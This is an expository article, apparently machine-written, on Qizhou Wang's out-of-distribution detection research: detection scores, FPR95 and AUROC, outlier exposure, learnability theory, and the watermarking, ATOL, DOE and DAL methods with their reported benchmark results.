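# Qizhou Wang's research on out-of-distribution detection and its relevance to AI safety

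## What out-of-distribution detection is and how Qizhou Wang came to work on it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the machine-learning task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned. For example, an image classifier that has learned ten types of object, including horses, ships and trucks, but not bicycles, cannot label a photograph of a bicycle correctly. It still computes ten probabilities that add up to one, and it may assign 97% to "horse", as it would for a real horse. An OOD detector checks such outputs and can withhold the answer and, for example, pass the photograph to a person. Qizhou Wang, a machine-learning researcher at the RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP) in Tokyo, has published OOD detection methods since 2022, most of them with Bo Han of Hong Kong Baptist University.

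The bicycle example is invented, but the failure is common. *A Tutorial on Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, 2023) shows a model trained on driving footage making overconfident predictions about a helicopter. Newer networks still have this problem. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (Regmi, 2026) reports that deep networks can often mistake OOD inputs for familiar ones, and that detection is hardest when the two look much alike.

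### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and classes as the training data. OOD data belong to classes the classifier did not learn. Whether an input is OOD therefore depends on the classifier. A bicycle is OOD for a network with the ten classes above but ID for one whose classes include "bicycle".

In the conference tutorial *Handling Out-of-distribution Data in the Open World*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, a change in which classes appear, from covariate shift, a change in how known classes look. A horse-drawn carriage on the road is a semantic shift for a system that recognizes only standard vehicles. A truck in heavy snow is a covariate shift, and the system should still classify it as a truck. Wang's detection papers deal with semantic shift, so by their definition a detector that flags the snowy truck has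 made a mistake, even though an engineer might find the warning useful.

Wang's papers motivate OOD detection with applications where a confident wrong answer can injure someone. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, name autonomous driving and medical analysis. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by a different group, explain that a diagnostic model without a detector will label an unknown disease as one of the known ones, and that a driving system that detects an unknown scene can hand control to a human. The survey also distinguishes OOD detection from related tasks. Misclassification detection, for instance, looks for wrong answers on ID inputs, such as a horse labelled a deer, which OOD detection does not aim to catch.

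### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors in this literature reduce an input to one number and compare it with a cut-off. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking for Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the rule as

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } s(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the score and $\tau$ the threshold. The score comes from the network's logits, the raw outputs $f_1(x),\dots,f_C(x)$, one for each of the $C$ classes. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

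$$\text{softmax}_k f(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Three scores recur throughout the field:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\,\text{softmax}_k f(x),\qquad s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x)=\max_k f_k(x),\qquad s_{\text{FE}}(x)=\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability the network assigns to any class. MaxLogit is the largest logit before the softmax. The free energy score sums over all the logits (the formula here sets its temperature parameter to 1, as Wang's papers do). All three are post-hoc methods, which need only a trained classifier and do not change its parameters.

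Invented logits for a classifier of three classes show how far the scores can disagree.

| Input | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 5 | 0.976 | 10 | 10.02 |
| B | 5, 1, 0 | 0.976 | 5 | 5.02 |
| C | 9.5, 9, 8.9 | 0.464 | 9.5 | 10.27 |

Every logit of B is 5 lower than the matching logit of A. The softmax cancels any constant that all the logits share, so A and B have identical MSP scores, and no MSP threshold can separate them. A threshold of 8 on MaxLogit or free energy accepts A and flags B. Input C has large logits for all three classes, with none clearly the largest. An MSP threshold of 0.9 flags C, while free energy ranks it above A. Whether C should be flagged depends on what the input is, which can't be determined from the logits. The reason Wang and colleagues give for preferring free energy as a default is that it partly follows the density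 of the inputs, which makes it less prone to overconfidence than the softmax score.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is lowered just enough to accept 950 of the ID inputs. If it also accepts 200 OOD inputs, its FPR95 is 20%. Lower is better. Because the threshold is set this way, every detector wrongly flags the other 50 ID inputs.

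AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one ID input and one OOD input in which the ID input has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. If the count is 930,000 out of a million pairs, AUROC is 93%. A detector that scores at random gets 50%. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can be high even when FPR95 is poor.

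FPR95 values are not always comparable across papers, because papers define the metric in two ways. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Wang's papers use the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID when the detector correctly accepts 95% of ID inputs. The two values can differ considerably for the same detector, but AUROC is the same under both definitions.

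### Outlier exposure

A post-hoc score can only use what ordinary training has left in the network, and ordinary training never penalises confidence on a bicycle. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the training. Their method, outlier exposure, gives the network a second set of data, the auxiliary outliers, and penalises confident predictions on it. For a classifier the objective to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log \text{softmax}_y f(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k}\log \text{softmax}_k f(x)\Big]$$

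The ID term is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class $y$. The outlier term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all $C$ classes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. With three classes, the outlier term's minimum is $\log 3$, about 1.10. If input B in the table, with 97.6% on one class, were used as an auxiliary outlier, its loss would be 3.02, and training would make its prediction more even.

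The watermarking paper is the better source for implementing the loss from Wang's papers, because *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) omits the logarithm. Since probabilities sum to one, the loss without the logarithm equals $-1/C$ for every input and has no effect on training. The surrounding sentence describes the correct loss, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

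Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of pictures from the web, after they removed any that also appear in the CIFAR collections. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, fine-tuned the network for ten passes over the data, and tested it on kinds of outlier kept out of training. By their own convention, FPR95 for the MSP score fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, FPR95 fell less, from 62.7% to 38.5%.

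A classifier of house numbers, trained with natural photographs as its auxiliary outliers, also learned to flag quite different inputs, including emojis and letters of the alphabet. But the choice of outliers mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

That failed trial shows the weakness that most of Wang's work addresses. The auxiliary outliers are whatever sample was available. The unseen outliers, which the detector meets after training, may come from a different distribution, and the loss doesn't directly constrain the network's confidence there. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the two distributions a gap, referred to here as the "outlier gap". Collecting more data doesn't easily close it. Zheng and colleagues note that one can define OOD data as everything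 whose true label is outside the classifier's list, and no finite sample represents all of that. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the problem with an error bound that loosens as the gap widens.

### When detection can be learned at all

Because auxiliary outliers can be this unreliable, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), including Han, studied when detection can work without them in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which studies whether an algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as its training sample grows. In their setting, the algorithm trains only on ID samples. Detection is learnable for a given family of ID and OOD distributions if a single algorithm succeeds on every member of the family.

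Every such algorithm fails when ID and OOD data overlap, meaning that both distributions can produce inputs in the same region of input space. At CIFAR resolution, for example, a blurred, truck-like shape might be a large truck from the "truck" class of CIFAR-10 or a pickup from the "pickup truck" class of CIFAR-100. Suppose a tenth of the ID inputs and a tenth of the OOD inputs fall in such a region and look alike there. A detector that accepts inputs in the region gets a tenth of the OOD inputs wrong, while one that flags them gets a tenth of the ID inputs wrong. If $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs among all the detector's inputs, accepting adds $0.1\alpha$ to the overall error and flagging adds $0.1(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.1$ accepting adds 1% and flagging adds 9%, and at $\alpha=0.9$ the figures are reversed. ID samples carry no information about $\alpha$, so whichever policy the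 algorithm uses will be wrong for some values of $\alpha$, however many ID samples it receives.

The proof by Fang and colleagues generalises this arithmetic. The error of any fixed detector is a straight line in $\alpha$. The best achievable error is that of whichever policy has the lower error at each $\alpha$, so under overlap it bends, and no fixed detector can match it at every $\alpha$. The theorem also assumes that the available classifiers include some with no ID error and some with no OOD error, which practical networks can roughly provide by accepting or flagging everything. The result depends largely on $\alpha$ being unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a definition in which the algorithm knows $\alpha$ beforehand, and there detection can be learnable despite overlap, though few operators will know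 $\alpha$ in practice.

Removing the overlap is not enough, because a finite sample shows where some ID inputs lie but not where the ID region ends, and OOD inputs may begin right at its edge. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection over all non-overlapping pairs is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice.

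Distance between ID and OOD data does help. If every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance from every ID input, an algorithm can safely accept whatever falls within that distance of a training example, and with more examples the accepted area fills the ID region. Outliers that plainly differ from the ID data, such as handwritten digits shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, are called far-OOD. Fang and colleagues showed that detecting them is learnable with a suitable family of classifiers. Near-OOD outliers resemble the ID data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, and may overlap with it. Fang and colleagues left the theory for this case open. The chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*, Agarwal, Oh and colleagues (2022) single out the near-OOD question as one the paper raises.

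Later work has kept the general picture but revised some of the conditions under which OOD detection can succeed. Fang, Li and colleagues extended the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) and concluded that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". Garov and Chaudhuri disproved one of the original paper's conjectures by showing that non-overlap can be insufficient even under a weaker standard, which lets the necessary sample size vary from one distribution to another. Under that standard, they also found more cases where detection can succeed, for example when the ID and OOD data do not overlap and one side has a smoothly varying density. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have such properties. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture about benchmarks and does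 not guarantee that a detector will work in a particular deployment.

### Wang's route into the subject

Wang did a PhD under Han at Hong Kong Baptist University from 2021 to 2025. The earliest papers on Wang's personal website, from 2021, study how wrong labels in training data, or small changes an attacker makes to inputs, can mislead a classifier. Wang's first paper on OOD detection, about watermarking, appeared at NeurIPS 2022.

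Wang's later work drew on this theory. Zheng and colleagues, with Wang as joint first author, required their training data to meet the no-overlap condition. Wang and colleagues, with Zhen Fang as joint first author, cite the strength of the theory's conditions as a reason to use auxiliary outliers. The main papers are watermarking (2022), which adds a fixed pattern to every input; DOE (2023) and DAL (2023), which train against harder variants of the auxiliary outliers; ATOL (2023), which trains on generated images; and two journal articles, *W-DOE* (2025) and *On the Two Facets to Conquer Wild Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026).

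Wang has been a postdoctoral researcher in Masashi Sugiyama's team at RIKEN AIP since 2026, and now works mainly on the post-training of large language models, including methods that make a model forget selected material. OOD detection is now the smaller part of Wang's output, but Wang is still involved in it. At the AAAI-26 conference in January 2026, the tutorial by Zhu and colleagues spent an hour each on post-hoc detection, generalisation under covariate shift, and detectors that learn through training, with Wang teaching the third hour.

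## Building a detector without real outlier data

Two of Wang's methods are for engineers who have ID data but no outliers to train on. Watermarking changes the classifier's inputs and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. ATOL (auxiliary task-based OOD learning) retrains the classifier on generated images.

### When the classifier cannot be retrained

Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) found in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* that adding one fixed pattern to every input can make a trained network perform a task it was never trained for. Such patterns made six ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into a thousand classes, perform a counting task and classify handwritten digits. Elsayed and colleagues presented this "reprogramming" as an attack on other people's models. Wang and colleagues used it for OOD detection and called the pattern a watermark.

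The watermark $w$ is an array of the same size as the input, so for a CIFAR image it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The detector computes the score of $x+w$ instead of $x$. Training keeps the network fixed and adjusts $w$ to minimise

$$L(w)=\sum_i \ell_{\text{ID}}(x_i+w,\,y_i)+\beta\sum_j \ell_{\text{OOD}}(\epsilon_j+w)$$

where the $x_i$ are ID training images with labels $y_i$, the $\epsilon_j$ are arrays of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ is a weight. The first sum falls when watermarked ID images get high scores. The second falls when the watermark plus noise, with no ID image underneath, gets a low score. For the MSP score, the two losses are the ones that outlier exposure uses. For free energy, they are

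$$\ell_{\text{ID}}=\sum_k e^{-f_k/T_1},\qquad \ell_{\text{OOD}}=\sum_k e^{f_k/T_2}$$

with two temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$. Wang and colleagues left out the logarithm in the free energy score because it made optimisation difficult. The ID loss is therefore only a proxy for the score: it depends mostly on the smallest logit, and the score mostly on the largest.

This objective includes no outliers. The hope is that a watermarked image of a bicycle will get a low score because, like watermarked noise, it lacks the patterns of the ID classes. The loss doesn't guarantee this, but the noise helps. On CIFAR-10 with the MSP score, FPR95 was 38.66% with $\sigma=0.4$ and 48.71% with no noise.

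To update the watermark, Wang and colleagues compute the gradient of the loss and keep only its sign, so that every number in the watermark moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. A number with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 3. They combine this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours watermarks whose close neighbours also have a low loss. Each step first makes a trial move of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then takes the gradient from that point and applies it to the original watermark:

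$$\kappa=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2},\qquad w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla L(w+\kappa)\big)$$

In the same CIFAR-10 setting, FPR95 was 39.12% at $\rho=1$ and 43.04% without the trial move. At $\rho=5$ it was 60.02%, worse than with no watermark. The paper's pseudo-code omits the sign function, so implementations should follow the equations.

An older method, ODIN, also perturbs inputs, but it computes a new perturbation for each one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use

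$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

where $S$ is the MSP score after dividing the logits by a temperature $T$, which can be as high as 1,000. The perturbation raises the score of any input, but it tends to raise ID scores more, which widens the gap. ODIN needs no training. It does need a forward pass, a backward pass for the gradient and a second forward pass for every test image, while a watermark needs one addition and one forward pass.

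Both methods still use some outlier data to tune their settings. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images held out from each outlier test set, but found that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a way to choose $\varepsilon$ without outliers. Wang and colleagues tuned $\sigma$, $\rho$ and $\beta$ on validation images from the same five outlier datasets that they used for testing. They also tried tuning on Tiny ImageNet, a different collection of small photographs, and the watermark kept most of its benefit, reducing FPR95 from 54.43% to 39.75% with the MSP score on CIFAR-10.

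The main results are averages over the five outlier datasets.

| ID data | Score | FPR95 without watermark | FPR95 with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 55.70% | 42.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Free energy | 37.67% | 23.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 82.97% | 79.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Free energy | 81.61% | 77.07% |
| ImageNet | MSP | 54.93% | 40.50% |
| ImageNet | Free energy | 52.73% | 43.23% |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is small, and the detector still accepts more than three quarters of the outliers. In the same tests, a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of each class, accepted 55.63% of them without a watermark. The benefit also shrinks when the network is already good at detection. For ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, the watermark reduced FPR95 on ImageNet only from 21.64% to 20.61% with free energy scoring.

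The averages obscure a case in which detection got worse. With the MSP score on ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 52.45% to 11.54% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, but rose from 28.49% to 44.58% on SVHN, a set of house numbers. With the free-energy score, it fell on SVHN too, from 27.60% to 12.85%. An engineer with no outliers to test on could not notice an increase like the one with MSP.

Watermarks also do not carry over from one dataset to another. When Wang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 watermark on CIFAR-100, FPR95 rose from 82.97% with no watermark to 94.79%, close to the 95% that random scores would give.

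A watermark covers part of the image, so it lowers classification accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.84% to 93.49% with the free energy watermark and to 91.85% with the MSP one. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem in ODIN by using the perturbed image only for detection and classifying the original. The same approach should work for watermarks, though it would require a second forward pass.

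### When the classifier can be retrained

If retraining is possible, outlier exposure is the natural choice, but it needs outliers. These can be rare, specific to one domain or expensive to collect, according to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). Generated images are a possible substitute. An image generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Several earlier methods trained a generator on ID data and then selected the pictures that seemed least like that data.

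A generator trained on images of horses produces more horses, and if one of them is selected as an "outlier", the classifier learns to make uncertain predictions about horses. Zheng and colleagues call this mistaken OOD generation. To measure its effect, they trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on real outliers and replaced a growing share of them with ID images. FPR95 rose from 35.70% with no ID images to 64.21% when ID images made up three quarters of the supposed outliers.

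ATOL, their remedy, sets up an artificial detection task instead of trying to select better outliers. The task uses only generated images, with some treated as ID and the rest as outliers. ATOL then ties the ID side of the task to the real ID data.

ATOL first divides the generator's latent space by placing one Gaussian cluster there for each class, with every coordinate of a cluster's centre set at random to 5 or −5. Let $M(z)$ be the combined density of the clusters at latent vector $z$. The generator produces ID images from vectors drawn from the clusters where $M(z)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Each image takes the label of its cluster, though images labelled "horse" need not look like horses. The generator produces outliers from vectors drawn uniformly from the region where $M(z)\le\tau$, so no vector can belong to both groups.

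Two distant latent vectors could still produce the same picture. The second step therefore adjusts the generator so that distances between pictures follow distances between latent vectors. It minimises the negative correlation

$$\ell_{\text{reg}}=-\frac{\mathbb{E}[d_z\,d_x]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d_z^2]\;\mathbb{E}[d_x^2]}}$$

where $d_z$ is the distance between two latent vectors minus the average such distance, and $d_x$ is the same for the two pictures. The published formula lacks the squares in the denominator. Since $d_z$ and $d_x$ both average zero, it would divide by zero as printed.

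The third step trains the classifier on real and generated images together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real ID}}[\ell_{\text{CE}}]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen. ID}}[\ell_{\text{CE}}]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen. outliers}}[\ell_{\text{OE}}]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen. ID}}[\ell_{\text{align}}]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ is the outlier exposure penalty. The alignment loss $\ell_{\text{align}}$ compares the internal features of a generated image with those of a batch of real ones. It pulls a generated "horse" towards real horses and away from real images of other classes. After training, the detector uses the MaxLogit score.

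The argument for ATOL rests on two conditions, disjointness and alignment. Disjointness means that the generated ID images and the generated outliers do not overlap, so the network can learn to give them separate features. Alignment means that the generated ID images have the same distribution of features as the real ones, so the generated outliers are separate from the real ID images too. Penalising confidence on the outliers should then not harm how the network handles real ID images, such as photos of horses.

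Without disjointness, the same picture could appear in the artificial task as both normal data and an outlier, and that overlap makes detection unlearnable. Alignment is also needed because the network could otherwise solve the artificial task perfectly and still give real horses the same features as the generated outliers.

The conclusion is limited because ATOL can only use generated pictures that differ from real ones in some way the network can detect. If a generated outlier were identical to a possible photograph of a horse, the network would give both pictures the same features and could not separate the outlier from the real horses. The two conditions could then not both hold in a network that has solved the artificial task.

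The implementation also meets the conditions only approximately. The two latent regions do not overlap, but they share a border, so there is no gap between them. Even if distances are highly correlated, a few distant vectors could still produce nearly the same picture. The alignment loss pulls images of the same class together but does not measure whether the two distributions match. And the proof assumes a training loss close to zero.

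Zheng and colleagues removed the components one at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Version | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATOL | 14.54% | 55.06% |
| No alignment loss | 22.29% | 74.20% |
| No distance regulariser | 41.13% | 82.80% |
| No separation in latent space | 87.64% | 92.90% |

The order fits the theory. When the two latent regions overlap, training gives the network contradictory instructions, and the detector is close to useless.

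Zheng and colleagues compared ATOL with five other methods that generate outliers, using the same generator for all. ManifoldGAN was the strongest competitor on CIFAR-10, where its average FPR95 was 26.68% against ATOL's 14.66%, and on ImageNet, where it was 72.50% against 51.80%. On CIFAR-100, the average was 55.22% for ATOL, 70.73% for G2D and 73.54% for ManifoldGAN.

ATOL works even when its generator has random parameters and hasn't been trained on any images. FPR95 was then 20.78% on CIFAR-10 and 65.69% on CIFAR-100, still better than all five competitors. This suggests that the outliers don't have to look realistic, which is surprising because training on images distorted with noise hadn't helped the network in the original outlier exposure experiments. Better generators still improve the results. With BigGAN, a more advanced generator, FPR95 was 8.61% on CIFAR-10 and 36.72% on CIFAR-100.

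These numbers should be read with caution. The CIFAR-100 average includes both 13.45% on one set of cropped scenes and 75.30% on Places365, another set of scenes. KNN+, a nearest-neighbour detector, did better on CIFAR-100, at 51.75%, than ATOL with its default generator. Zheng and colleagues list five repeat runs on CIFAR-10 to show that the results are stable, but the spread across them is not a clean measure of chance variation. The FPR95 figures of one run are identical to those they give elsewhere for a different network, and the figures of another are identical to those for a different generator.

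ATOL's extra training is fast for a method of this kind. It fine-tunes for ten passes over the data, each taking about 57 seconds on CIFAR, compared with 159 seconds for ManifoldGAN. The greater drawback is complexity, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. ATOL constrains both the generator and the classifier, and it has several settings to choose. They chose these settings using validation outliers, and the choice affects performance. Changing the width of the latent clusters moved FPR95 on CIFAR-100 between 56% and 64%.

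Later methods have better image generators but face the same problem. In *BOOD*, Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) take the features of ID images near the boundary between classes, push them across it and turn them into pictures with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind most current image tools. They report an average FPR95 of 10.67% on CIFAR-100, compared with 40.31% for the best earlier method they tested. However, a feature pushed out of the "horse" region may produce a picture of another ID class, such as deer, instead of an outlier.

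Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, warn that a point far from the training data may have drifted towards another class, or may not decode into a meaningful picture. Their method keeps each candidate close to the class it came from, but a picture that stays close enough to "horse" may still be a horse, and so would not count as OOD under Wang's definition. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) likewise notes that synthetic outliers can overlap with normal data when the latent space separates the two poorly.

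### Choosing between watermarking and ATOL

Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on the same benchmarks. FPR95 was 14.31% for ATOL and 20.33% for watermarking on CIFAR-10, 55.52% and 75.70% on CIFAR-100, and 51.80% and 75.24% on ImageNet. ATOL is therefore the better starting point for an engineer who is free to retrain. If a clean set of real outliers is available, ordinary outlier exposure may be better still, since its FPR95 was 10.76% on CIFAR-10 and 39.49% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet its FPR95 was much higher, at 73.80%, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to overlap between the collected outliers and the ID classes.

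An engineer who cannot change a classifier can use watermarking if they have in-distribution training data and can compute gradients through the network. If the model is behind an interface that returns only probabilities, they cannot use watermarking or ODIN, but they can still use scores such as maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The evidence for using a watermark is strongest when there are few classes. On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues found it no better than the plain MSP score, at 75.22%, whereas Wang and colleagues had measured a gain of 14 points with a different network and mostly different outliers. The two papers also report different results for ODIN on CIFAR-100. Its FPR95 is 81.51% in the watermarking paper, worse than the free energy watermark, but 60.41% in the ATOL paper, much better than the watermark. With a hundred classes or more, it makes sense to try ODIN and a Mahalanobis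 detector before a watermark.

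## Training a detector when the unseen outliers will differ from the sample

Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be unconfident on a sample of real outliers, but the outliers it is given in use may differ from that sample. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with photographs of furniture and buildings as outliers may be given images of bicycles. Two of Wang's methods, DOE and DAL, address this gap by turning the auxiliary outliers into harder ones during training, so that the classifier learns from more than the sample contains. Some newer work collects outliers where the classifier is deployed, which narrows the gap but brings in-distribution images into the outlier set.

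### DOE: changing the weights instead of the images

DOE (distributional-agnostic outlier exposure) perturbs the network's weights to create new outliers without an image generator. If a unit multiplies its input by a weight of 2, an input of 3 gives 6. Raising the weight to 2.2 gives 6.6, which is what the original unit would have computed for an input of 3.3. The later layers receive 6.6 in both cases, so changing the weight affects them in the same way as changing the input.

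Wang and colleagues extend this to a whole layer with weight matrix $V$ and input $z$, followed by the usual ReLU step, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\max\{0,\;V(I+\alpha A)\,z\}=\max\{0,\;V\,[(I+\alpha A)z]\}$$

The left side is a perturbed layer with the original input, and the right side is the original layer with a transformed input. The matrix $A$ determines the kind of change and $\alpha$ determines its strength. Perturbing a network's weights while it trains on a photograph of a chair therefore has the same effect as training it on a transformed version of the photograph, without having to generate that version.

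A theorem in the paper extends this argument back through all the layers to the input image. If every $A$ has positive eigenvalues and every weight matrix is invertible, the transformed images follow a different distribution from the originals. Real classifiers don't meet the second condition, because an invertible matrix has as many outputs as inputs and a CIFAR-10 classifier reduces 3,072 numbers to 10. The conclusion is also weak. Slightly brighter pictures of the same chairs would follow a different distribution too, and the theorem doesn't show that the transformed outliers are any closer to bicycles.

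### Searching for the worst regret

Many perturbations produce outliers that the network already handles well. DOE searches for the perturbation with the largest regret, which is the network's current outlier loss minus the lowest loss that any network of its kind could reach on the same data. If one transformed batch has a loss of 3.0 and no such network could get it below 2.9, its regret is 0.1. A batch with a loss of 2.0 that could fall to 1.1, the minimum for three classes, has a regret of 0.9, so training on it could reduce the loss more.

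With $\theta$ for all the network's weights and $P$ for the perturbation, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ID}}(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert P\rVert\le 1}\Big[L_{\text{OE}}(\theta+\alpha P)-\min_{\theta'}L_{\text{OE}}(\theta'+\alpha P)\Big]$$

Computing the inner minimum exactly would mean training a new network for every candidate $P$. Wang and colleagues instead multiply all the logits by a number $\sigma$ and measure how fast the loss changes at $\sigma=1$:

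$$\text{regret}\approx\Big(\tfrac{\partial}{\partial\sigma}L_{\text{OE}}(\sigma f)\big|_{\sigma=1}\Big)^2$$

For a single input, this derivative is the average of the logits weighted by their softmax probabilities, minus their plain average. For input B, with logits 5, 1 and 0, it is 4.90 − 2 = 2.90, and squaring it gives an estimated regret of 8.4. Input C, with logits 9.5, 9 and 8.9, has an estimated regret of only 0.005 because its prediction is already fairly even. The estimate is rough because it reflects the possible gain from rescaling the logits, not from retraining. It was still useful on CIFAR-100, where searching for the largest regret gave an FPR95 of 25.74%, compared with 30.33% for searching for the largest loss.

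On CIFAR, DOE spends the first five of its ten passes over the data on ordinary outlier exposure. After that, each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of ID images and a batch of auxiliary outliers.
2. Starting from $P=0$, compute the gradient of the estimated regret with respect to $P$, and normalise it.
3. Blend the result into a running average of earlier perturbations, so that a single odd batch has little influence.
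4. Compute the ID loss with the original weights and the outlier loss with the perturbed ones, then update $\theta$ to reduce their weighted sum.

The perturbation strength $\alpha$ is drawn at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 at each training step. Always using 0.1 raised FPR95 on CIFAR-100 to 53.20%, worse than outlier exposure. After training, the detector drops the perturbation and uses the MaxLogit score.

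DOE relies on the transformed outliers still being valid OOD data. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable because nothing in the objective pulls the outliers towards the ID data. But the objective doesn't keep them away from it either, and nobody can check them by eye because DOE never produces them as images. A perturbation that made a chair look like a horse to the network would train it to be uncertain about horses, which is the mistake that ATOL is meant to prevent. Classification accuracy is somewhat reassuring, since on CIFAR-100 it was 74.51% after DOE, close to the 75.33% after outlier exposure.

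### How much DOE gains

The CIFAR tests used auxiliary outliers from Tiny ImageNet, and the ImageNet tests used outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the larger ImageNet collection. The table gives average FPR95.

| ID data | Outlier exposure, MSP | Outlier exposure, MaxLogit | DOE, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.41% | 11.07% | 5.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.68% | 35.95% | 25.38% |
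| ImageNet | 73.80% | 71.25% | 59.83% |

The paper mainly compares the first and last columns, which differ in scoring function as well as training. On CIFAR-100, almost half of the 20-point improvement comes from switching to MaxLogit.

The search accounts for only part of the rest. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with uniform random noise on the weights, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 32.50%. Measured from 45.68%, random noise achieves about two thirds of DOE's gain. If the noise version also used MaxLogit, 35.95% is the fairer starting point, and noise achieves about one third of the gain. Either way, the search lowers FPR95 by about seven points more than noise does, and an engineer who wants something simpler could start with the noise.

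The improvement also varied across test sets. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 55.15% to 19.20% for house numbers, but only from 65.85% to 58.00% for the scenes in Places365. Over five repeat runs in the same paper, FPR95 across the test sets averaged about 29.3% for DOE, four points worse than the main result, and 45.0% for outlier exposure.

Wang and colleagues also tried distributionally robust optimisation, an older approach that trains for the worst distribution in some set around the training data. One common version can only reweight the existing examples, so it can give buildings more weight and furniture less, but it can't add bicycles if the sample has none. Its FPR95 was 46.93%, no better than plain outlier exposure, which fits the idea that training has to go beyond the sample.

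### DAL: a bound on the outlier gap

The learning bound for DOE covers only the auxiliary outliers, not unseen ones. DAL (distributional-augmented OOD learning), by Wang, Zhen Fang and four coauthors, starts from a guarantee for unseen outliers. It measures the gap between auxiliary and unseen outliers by the Wasserstein distance. If two distributions are piles of sand, this is the smallest average distance the grains must be moved to turn one pile into the other. Two identically shaped piles with centres 3 metres apart have a Wasserstein distance of 3 metres.

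For a network $\hat\theta$ trained by outlier exposure, Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$R(\hat\theta)\le\min_\theta\big[R_{\text{ID}}(\theta)+\lambda R_{\text{aux}}(\theta)\big]+\lambda L\,W+\text{sampling error}$$

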